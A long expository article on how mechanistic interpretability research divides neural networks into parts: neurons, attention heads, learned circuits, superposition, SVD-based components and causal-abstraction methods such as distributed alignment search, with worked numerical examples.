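# Fixed or Learned Parts: How Interpretability Research Divides a Neural Network's Computation

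## Splitting a network into parts: given units and learned components

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by the computation inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a body of data, and the weights stay fixed after that. When the network runs on an input, it produces intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from input to input. Developers choose the training procedure but not the algorithm the network learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

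Researchers therefore try to work the algorithm out afterwards. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe this reverse engineering as a cycle of breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. The first step, decomposition, constrains the others. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that if the network is divided badly, correct descriptions of the parts can still fail to add up to an explanation of the whole. Researchers can't avoid choosing how to divide the network by leaving it to an algorithm. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even "unsupervised" methods, which need no labelled examples, assume something about which components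 deserve study.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which have built-in parts. For example, the small transformer that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has four layers and about 67 million weights. It predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from a vocabulary of 50,277.

At each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in this model. The vector starts as a code for the token at that position. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting code and all the layer outputs so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the stream to a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* because the stream does no processing itself.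 After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

Each layer has two stages. The first, attention, moves information between positions. This model has six attention heads per layer, 24 in all. Each head computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs are summed, although software usually computes them in one large multiplication. The second stage, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. A matrix turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, a nonlinear function acts on each of these separately (roughly, it keeps positive values and suppresses negative ones), and a second matrix reduces the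 result to 768 numbers. Each of the 3,072 is a neuron, and the whole model has 12,288 neurons.

Neurons are more plausible as natural parts of a network than the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single coordinate is special. Applying the same rotation to the neurons would change the function, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. But a neuron may still not have a single intelligible role. A network may store more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions (superposition), and one neuron then takes part in several features. Layers may not be natural parts either. Gauderis and colleagues note that a computation spread over several layers can sometimes be collapsed into fewer, which makes depth partly a matter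 of implementation.

### How much to settle in advance

Methods differ in what the researcher settles before examining the trained model and what optimisation finds afterwards.

At one end, the researcher chooses both the units, usually neurons or heads, and the rule for selecting among them. The researcher ablates each unit in turn, which means replacing its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs or with its value on some other input, and keeps the units whose removal changes the output most. A partial ablation only scales down the unit's activation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, consider it an advantage that this search is comprehensive and needs no theory of how the model does the task. The search becomes difficult when it has to cover groups of units. The 24 heads above form almost 17 million subsets, and the number of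 subsets of the neurons in one layer has 925 digits.

A researcher can instead keep the given units and learn which ones to select. Optimisation adjusts a mask, one number between 0 and 1 for every unit, until few units remain and the output is still correct. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that mask optimisation and attribution methods (which score units by their estimated influence on the output) were the best at locating the components that matter for a task. But a mask can only select from the given units, so if the relevant computation is spread across all of them, even the best mask will keep many of them.

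Researchers can also fix the explanation and learn its location. For example, they might propose that the model compares two numbers and stores the answer as a yes-or-no variable, then use optimisation to search the activations for that variable. Its location may be a direction that draws on hundreds of neurons. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as finding components for given roles, unlike reverse engineering, which starts with components and identifies their roles. The method requires someone to guess the role first.

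At the other end, the units themselves are learned. The researcher supplies a criterion, typically that few parts should be active on any one input, and optimisation produces the parts without anyone specifying beforehand what they should represent. Sparse autoencoders do this for activations and parameter decomposition does it for weights. A learned unit can span neurons, heads or both. However, Mueller and colleagues note in their survey that there are infinitely many directions to search, and that the search adds parameters that are not in the model and introduces randomness from the optimisation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that the features found this way are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity. In *MIB*, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons at locating a known variable.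 Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit as an empirical hypothesis and checking it against evidence from other levels. For example, if a single neuron seems to carry a computation, one can test whether the rest of the population carries it too.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and every input lies along (1, 1) or (1, −1). Dividing W by rows follows the architecture, because each row computes one output number, just as each row of an MLP's first matrix computes one neuron. The table compares this division with another way of writing W as a sum of two matrices, A and B.

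| Part | Top row | Bottom row | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix W | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |
| Top row only | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Bottom row only | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, −2) |
| A | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

Dividing the layer into A and B instead of rows reduces the number of parts active on each input, which researchers call L0, from two to one. The layer needs only A on the first input and only B on the second. A and B are also simple because each has rank one, meaning it responds to a single direction in the input and writes along a single direction in the output.

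The example slightly favors the learned parts because it leaves out the nonlinearity. If the layer then set negative outputs to zero, (2, −2) would become (2, 0), and the bottom row would be unnecessary on that input. The split into rows would still need two parts on (1, 1).

Endlessly many other sums also give W. For any matrix M at all, W equals M plus (W − M). The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) plus the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is a perfectly correct sum, and it needs both parts on both inputs. So the requirement that the parts sum to the weights cannot by itself pick out the right ones. What singles out A and B is the further demand that one part suffice on each input, and a different one each time. If A alone must give (4, 4) on (1, 1), and A and B together give (4, 4) as well, then B must give zero there. By the same reasoning A gives zero on (1, −1), and these conditions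 determine both matrices. (Without the words "a different one", W could count as its own single part. Bushnaq and colleagues add a demand for simplicity to rule out that sort of answer.)

The result also depends on the data. If the inputs lay along (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the layer would need both A and B for every input, while dividing it by columns would require only one part for each.

### Three senses of faithfulness

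An explanation has output faithfulness if running it in place of the model gives nearly the same output. It has mechanistic faithfulness if it reaches that output by the same internal computation as the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls these behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Parameter faithfulness applies only to decompositions of the weights, and means that the learned components sum to the model's weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls this property "faithfulness".

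The first sense can hold without the second. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms. Many procedures put a list in the same order, and you cannot tell from the sorted list which one ran. For a more exact example using the matrix W, let C have rows (4, 0) and (4, 0), and let D have rows (2, 0) and (−2, 0). C alone gives the right answer on (1, 1), and D alone gives it on (1, −1). They do not sum to W, but a third matrix E, with rows (−3, 1) and (−1, 3), makes up the difference and can stay switched off on every input. The outputs are then exact, L0 is one, and the parts sum to the weights, but W uses both input numbers, while C and D use only the first.

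Bushnaq and colleagues describe a full-scale version of this trick. One could invent a separate component for every training example, then add a filler so that the total matches the weights. The result would be a lookup table that reproduces every output but reveals nothing about the model. To rule this out, they require that any combination of the parts an input does not need can be removed without changing the output, not just all of them together. A and B meet this requirement, but C, D and E do not, because on (1, 1), removing E while keeping D changes the output from (4, 4) to (6, 2).

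Optimisation can produce unfaithful parts, which compute outputs differently from the original network. In an informal experiment, Olah trained a transcoder, a wide network that imitates a layer's outputs with few active units, on a function that computes the absolute value of each input number separately. When one particular input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a unit that recognised that input and produced its whole answer. The original function has no such mechanism, but memorising the answer used fewer active units than computing it number by number. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports another form of this failure in a model of Boolean logic, where transcoders that write to several layers replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

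Matching the intermediate activations does not prove that two models share a mechanism either. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) add correction terms to their replacement models so that every activation and output matches the original exactly on a chosen text. They then test whether the mechanisms match by perturbing both models and comparing the responses, which generally agreed, with some deviations. In practice faithfulness is a matter of degree, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) argues that the right way to measure it depends on the use. For example, a safety question may require a perfect match on some inputs, while a rough match would be enough elsewhere.

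Papers often measure output faithfulness with cross-entropy loss or KL divergence. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. KL divergence compares a replacement with the original model. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of the original's probabilities to the replacement's, weighted by the original's, and is zero only when both assign the same probability to every token. KL divergence is stricter, because two models can predict a text equally well and make different mistakes.

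Bushnaq and colleagues report a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 for their original model and between 2.72 and 3.02 for the decomposed one, depending on how they ablate the unneeded parts. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 6.7% on (geometric) average, and 3.02 to about 4.9%. The original model reached 3.02 after 8% of its training computation, so the gap is larger than it looks. These losses mean little without the number of parts kept, because almost any decomposition does better when more parts stay in. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore scores circuit-finding methods by their faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes.

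### What depends on the choice

The most visible consequence is for the length of explanations. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues has 9,972 parts in use, and an average of 205 are active at any one position in a text. An explanation of one prediction that had to mention all 9,972 would be too long to help much.

Whether the explanation holds on new inputs depends on the mechanism. If the small layer is given (1, 0), an input it has never received, W turns it into (3, 1). A and B contribute (2, 2) and (1, −1), which also add up to (3, 1). C and D, which were just as accurate on the familiar inputs, contribute (4, 4) and (2, −2), which add up to (6, 2) instead.

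Edits go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer wants to double the layer's response to (1, −1) and leave its response to (1, 1) alone. Doubling B inside W does this. Doubling the top row disturbs both responses. Doubling D makes the layer turn (1, 1) into (6, 2), even though D is inactive on that input. Transcoder parts also belong to a substitute network of a different form, so it is hard to tell which of the original weights to change. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as a reason for decomposing weights.

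## Circuits of neurons and attention heads, and why these units came into doubt

The first detailed circuits consisted of neurons in image classifiers. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, based this work on three claims: neural networks contain meaningful features, weights connect these features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. In practice a feature was often a single neuron. Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* gives examples of neurons that detect cars, curves, edges and floppy ears. If neurons are taken as the parts, the weights show how they connect. A large positive weight from one neuron to another means that activity in the first raises activity in the second, so the weights leading into a car detector show which simpler detectors it combines.

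Curves became the best-studied case. *Curve Detectors* reports curve-detecting neurons in every vision model that its authors had examined in detail, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then studied the circuit behind them in *Curve Circuits*. *Curve Detectors* argues that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, researchers might be able to reverse-engineer whole networks, but it notes that the field disagreed about whether neurons were meaningful at all.

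In language models, researchers turned to attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how this work moved from looking at heads to removing them. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found heads that linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the nouns they stood for. Others then showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, which made the patterns weak evidence of what a model used. Michel and colleagues (2019) therefore removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most made little difference. But a small effect could mean either that the head does nothing for the task or that another head does the same work.

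### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a complete behaviour through GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The task is to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, the model should add "Mary", the indirect object, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names. They compared the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable as the second. The correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of sentences.

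To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with the contribution it made when the names in the sentence were replaced by three unrelated ones. For three heads in the late layers, this caused a large drop in the logit difference. They then looked for the heads that influenced those three, and so on back towards the input. This technique, called path patching, led them to 26 heads in seven classes.

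The main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
2. At the final word, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) pick up this record and steer later heads away from John.
3. Three name-mover heads, which would otherwise attend to both names, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name by a second route. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The researchers also checked the proposed roles separately. When they passed a name through a name mover's output weights, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

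To test the circuit as a whole, they ablated every head outside it by replacing each activation with its average over sentences that had three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The average keeps what these sentences have in common, including that a name comes next, but removes which name it should be. The circuit alone still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

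Other tests went less well. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over the copying. They suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to such losses. Whatever the cause, a head's importance depends on which other heads are present, and researchers can't detect this by removing heads one at a time.

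The backup heads also show why a good output score doesn't establish that a circuit is complete. If a model runs two identical circuits and either is enough, one alone reproduces the output perfectly but is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst sets found some that left a gap of 3.09 between circuit and model, almost as large as the full model's original score of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model's output (a gap of 0.1, against 0.46), but it was less complete, and matched the model much less well when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes.

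The analysis also left the MLPs in place. The model could do the task with any one MLP after the first layer removed, but not with all of them removed, so part of the mechanism lies outside the 26 heads.

The circuit did predict that the model would make more errors if "Mary" were repeated too, since the model relies on detecting the repeated name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while with an extra sentence about John it was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

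Their circuit became the standard test for later methods. It is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes one such description, which credits Anthropic with work done mostly at Redwood Research. An AI agent that "rediscovers" the circuit may therefore be reproducing it from its training data.

### Learning which units to keep

Finding the circuit by hand took a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated that step with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph. Because the residual stream adds up all earlier outputs, every node has an edge, or connection, from every earlier one. To remove an edge, ACDC replaces one node's contribution to another's input with the value from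 a corrupted prompt, such as a sentence with different names. Other nodes still receive the original value.

ACDC starts with the full graph and tries each edge in turn, from output to input. It deletes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence from the original model by less than a chosen threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

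ACDC's search is greedy. It decides whether to keep each edge based on the edges that remain at that point, and it never revisits the decision. In one case, testing the edges in a different order changed the result. The search also tended to miss the negative name movers. These heads lower the score for the correct answer, so keeping them doesn't help a search that maximises that score. Even with KL divergence as the criterion, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

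Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replaced the search with optimisation. Each edge from node j to node i gets a mask z between 0 and 1, and node i receives

Σ over j of [ z · (j's normal output) + (1 − z) · (j's output on the corrupted prompt) ].

At z = 1 the edge is intact, at z = 0 it carries only corrupted information, and values in between let gradient descent adjust all the masks together. The model's weights stay frozen. In its simplest form the objective is

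loss = KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ · (number of edges kept),

where λ sets the price of an edge. Edge Pruning uses a variant with a target: if s is the current share of edges removed and t the target share, the penalty is λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)². Training raises λ₁ and λ₂ while the masks fall short of the target. The method also adds noise to the masks and clips them in a way that pushes most to exactly 0 or 1, and rounds the rest at the end.

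The table compares methods on the indirect-object task when each removes 96.6% of edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster alternative that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge instead of testing each one.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
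| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Guessing between the two names at random gives a KL divergence of about 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning's circuit does better than chance. Edge Pruning matched the quality of an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. A later method, described in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, narrows the graph by attribution before pruning it, which made it 46% faster than the baseline algorithms without loss of faithfulness.

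Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times larger. In evaluating Boolean expressions, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges reached 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. But the researchers could interpret only a small region of such a circuit. Better selection made circuits smaller but couldn't make the individual heads and MLPs easier to understand.

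Optimising masks also risks finding circuits that do not exist. As a control, Conmy and colleagues applied their methods to "reset" networks, which lack the trained network's ability. Subnetwork Probing, an earlier method that learns masks, could still lower its divergence on these networks, clearly when it replaced activations with zeros and to some extent when it replaced them with corrupted ones. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that the method was somewhat more prone to this error.

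### Scores that depend on the ablation

All these methods need a rule for what replaces a removed part. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed, for example, in whether they ablated nodes or edges, what replacement values they used, and whether they ablated at every position in the text.

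Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit. Its score, originally 87%, rose above 100% under some procedures and fell below zero under others. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below zero means it favours the wrong one. Ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating nodes, and replacing activations with those from one other prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with an average. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

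The score also depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit and the model disagree on many prompts.

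These discrepancies depend partly on what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in activations from another prompt preserves this information and the edge looks unnecessary. Setting the activations to zero destroys the information, and the edge becomes essential. Earlier automated methods had seemed to fail on this model because researchers searched for the circuit with one kind of ablation and scored the results with the other. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

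Neither answer is wrong. In the indirect-object task, a circuit found with zero ablation has to include the components that make the model produce a name at all, while one found with mean ablation can leave them out. Researchers who use learned masks still have to choose between ablations, because the optimisation minimises divergence under whichever one they pick.

### Neurons and superposition

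A circuit can pass every ablation test and still have parts that nobody can describe. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) illustrates polysemantic neurons with an image, published in 2017, of a neuron that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. If such a neuron is in a circuit, it is unclear which of its meanings the circuit uses. Early examples of this kind made neurons seem like the wrong units, though some researchers reinterpreted those examples in 2026.

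In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered superposition as an explanation. A network with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own perpendicular direction, but a high-dimensional space has a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. Features stored along these directions interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm if few features are present at once.

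They tested this on a small network. Its input is a list of n features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list x to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix transposed expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b is a list of learned constants. Training adjusts W and b to make the output x′ match the input.

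With two dimensions and b = 0, the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. The dot product is 1 for a direction with itself and −0.5 for any two different directions.

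| Features present | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature present, the interference is entirely negative and the ReLU removes it, so the output is exact. With two present, the network outputs each at half strength. With all three present, their directions cancel, and the network produces the same output as it would for an input with no features.

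Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is fully present with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise absent. The triangle's expected squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing the average for the third gives an error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the triangle's error is about a twelfth of that. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and for more frequent features the triangle is worse.

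The trained networks followed this pattern. When features were frequent, they stored only the most important ones, in perpendicular directions. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, arranged as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons. A purely linear network never did this, because it had no ReLU to remove the interference.

In the triangle, the first of the two stored numbers responds to all three features and the second responds to two of them. Someone examining either number alone would find it polysemantic, even though the features are distinct. The stored numbers aren't strictly neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on them, but Elhage and colleagues propose the same explanation for polysemantic neurons. They also trained small models that computed absolute values in superposition, so superposition isn't limited to storage.

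The experiment shows that superposition can happen under ordinary training. It doesn't show that superposition causes any particular polysemantic neuron in a large model, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise. But if the hypothesis holds, the meaningful units are directions that outnumber the neurons, and researchers have to learn them from the model because nothing in the architecture marks where they are. By May 2023, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a note on addressing superposition with dictionary learning, which searches for such directions by optimisation.

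The same toy network can also model superposed computation. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, treats it as a set of tiny circuits, each of which copies one feature from input to output. In this view, the 1s in WᵀW are the real connections and the −0.5s are "interference weights", a by-product of packing the features together. The article suggests that mechanistic analysis of a whole network may depend on being able to ignore interference weights. If many of the weights are by-products, it becomes much harder to read connections straight from the weights, as researchers did for curve neurons.

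### Behaviour spread over several heads

Attention heads raise a similar problem. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so several heads can each supply part of a result that none produces alone. The indirect-object circuit already contained three heads that copied the name and two that counteracted them.

A computation can also be spread over several heads because of how attention is structured. What a head copies from an earlier token doesn't depend on the token it is copying to. Suppose "A" followed later by "B" should give "C", while "A" followed later by "D" should give "E". A single head that attends to "A" writes the same thing in both cases. Two or more heads can attend to "A" in different proportions for "B" and "D", so that the sum of their outputs is right each time. *Gated Attention Blocks* studied patterns of this kind by training a modified attention block to imitate the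 original, with a penalty on using many heads. Each pattern that had been spread over several heads ended up in a single head of the modified block.

Other toy models showed different forms of sharing. In *Further investigation of attention superposition*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly defined five "attentional features", each of which a single head could capture, and trained a model with fewer than five heads to represent them. The resulting geometry strongly resembled the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, pairs of heads divided the tokens between them. Each head attended to whichever token present it ranked as most important, and the two heads ranked the tokens in opposite orders. Looking at only one of these heads would give a misleading idea of what the pair does.

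All of this evidence comes from small models with artificial data. It is weaker than the evidence about neurons, since researchers have seen polysemantic neurons in real networks. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues write in *Progress on Attention* that Anthropic made attention superposition a research priority partly because of a toy model. Methods that learn components of the weights have since found some components that span several heads. But heads are still useful to look at, and in May 2026 Luger, Kamath and colleagues released a tool for studying them one by one, described in *HeadVis*.

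### Finer units from a fixed rule

A head may also be too large a unit if it does several jobs. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) divided heads and MLPs with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to write any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. The directions that these matrices read are perpendicular to each other, and so are the directions they write. SVD splits the matrix W from the first section's worked example into exactly the parts A and B.

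In GPT-2 small, the matrix that determines where a head attends splits into 64 such parts, and the matrix that determines what the head writes splits into 65 with the constant terms included. Ahmad and colleagues gave each part a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to minimise KL divergence plus a penalty on the sum of the masks. This training only selects among the parts, which are computed algebraically.

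On the indirect-object task, the masks kept about 9% of the parts. The KL divergence was 0.21, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. Most of the heads that kept many parts were ones Wang and colleagues had found. Results varied on other tasks. The pruned model gave the same answer as the original 86% of the time for gendered pronouns, but only 33% of the time for the later-year task.

Ahmad and colleagues then looked inside head 9.6, one of the three name movers. One part responds to the first token of a text 20 to 25 times more strongly than to any other. Another separates names (average activation +3.5) from action words such as "went" and "gave" (−4.4). A third responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. So a head with one label may contain several distinguishable operations. These descriptions rest mainly on what activates each part, and the researchers acknowledge that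 they haven't established what each part causes.

SVD is reproducible because it involves no training, and its parts always sum to the original matrix. But it doesn't use the inputs, so it returns A and B even for data on which dividing W by columns would need fewer parts. A part's size is also an unreliable guide to its importance. Keeping the largest parts reproduced the model's behaviour much less well than keeping those the masks selected.

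Superposition causes a more basic problem. The matrix WᵀW from the triangle example handles three features but has rank two, so SVD can return at most two parts. These parts are equally large, so any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane satisfies the rule equally well. No such pair can match the three directions the network uses, which are 120 degrees apart. Masks can't correct this because they only scale the parts that SVD supplies. Ahmad and colleagues also decompose each head separately, so a computation shared between two heads stays split between them.

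## Fixing the explanation and learning where it sits in the network

Researchers can avoid splitting up a shared computation in this way by starting from the explanation. They write down an algorithm with named variables, then search the network for a place that plays the role of each variable.

The theory behind this approach is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. If τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, this means that

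τ(network's state on input x after change c) = algorithm's state on input τ(x) after change τ(c)

for every input and every change that has a translation. The definition refers to changes because correct outputs are weak evidence of how a network works. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), every image classifier in the class under study scored at least 97.6% on held-out images, and the ones that relied on the colour of the ink, a shortcut in their training data, scored 100%.

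### Swapping a variable between two runs

Researchers test the definition with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations at some location. Then they run it on another input, the base, but overwrite the activations at that location with the recorded values. They also run the algorithm on the base, with the corresponding variable set to the value it takes on the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Circuit researchers use the same kind of swap, but in an interchange intervention the algorithm predicts the resulting output.

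Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example of a network whose individual neurons don't match the variables of the algorithm proposed to explain it. The network takes two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and should output "true" only if both are true. It rotates the pair by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, then outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which always gives the right answer. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable, then combines them.

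Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If the first variable comes from the source, the algorithm has two true values and answers "true". The network's hidden numbers are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Replacing the base's first hidden number with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Undoing the rotation before the swap and restoring it afterwards gives (0.60, 1.28) instead, and the network answers "true", matching the algorithm. The network represents each variable as a direction across both neurons.

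### Learning the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Geiger and colleagues therefore learn it, with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS):

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each variable gets.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate both activations, copy the variable's coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and finish the base run.
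4. Work out what the algorithm outputs after the same swap, and measure how far the network's output is from it, using cross-entropy.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce this difference, and repeat with other pairs.

The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout, so training changes only the choice of directions.

For a single direction v of length one, the swap in step 3 is

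new activation = base + (v·source − v·base) v.

Suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (0, 2), and the variable lies along (1, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, each activation's coordinates are the sum and difference of its two numbers, up to a constant factor. The base has sum 4 and difference 2, and the source has sum 2 and difference −2. The swap takes the source's sum and keeps the base's difference, which gives (2, 0). Swapping either neuron alone would give (0, 1) or (3, 2), with sums of 1 and 5 instead of the source's 2, so neither would transfer the variable.

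Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Their algorithm has a yes-or-no variable for each pair. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search, 0.73 for the neurons closest to the learned directions, and about 0.50 for chance. These scores are the best of three runs on the training pairs, but the learned directions beat the neurons by a large margin.

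A perfect score doesn't establish what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues also tested a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 1.00. They then trained another rotation inside that subspace and found that the subspace split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words (0.97 to 0.98), so the model had stored the words there rather than the relation between them. In the equality network the same test failed (0.51), which suggests that this network did represent equality.

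### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it an item's price and told it to answer yes only if the price fell between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Trying every subspace size in a 4,096-dimensional layer would take too long, so they also learned the size, using masks whose values gradually approach 0 or 1. They call this version Boundless DAS.

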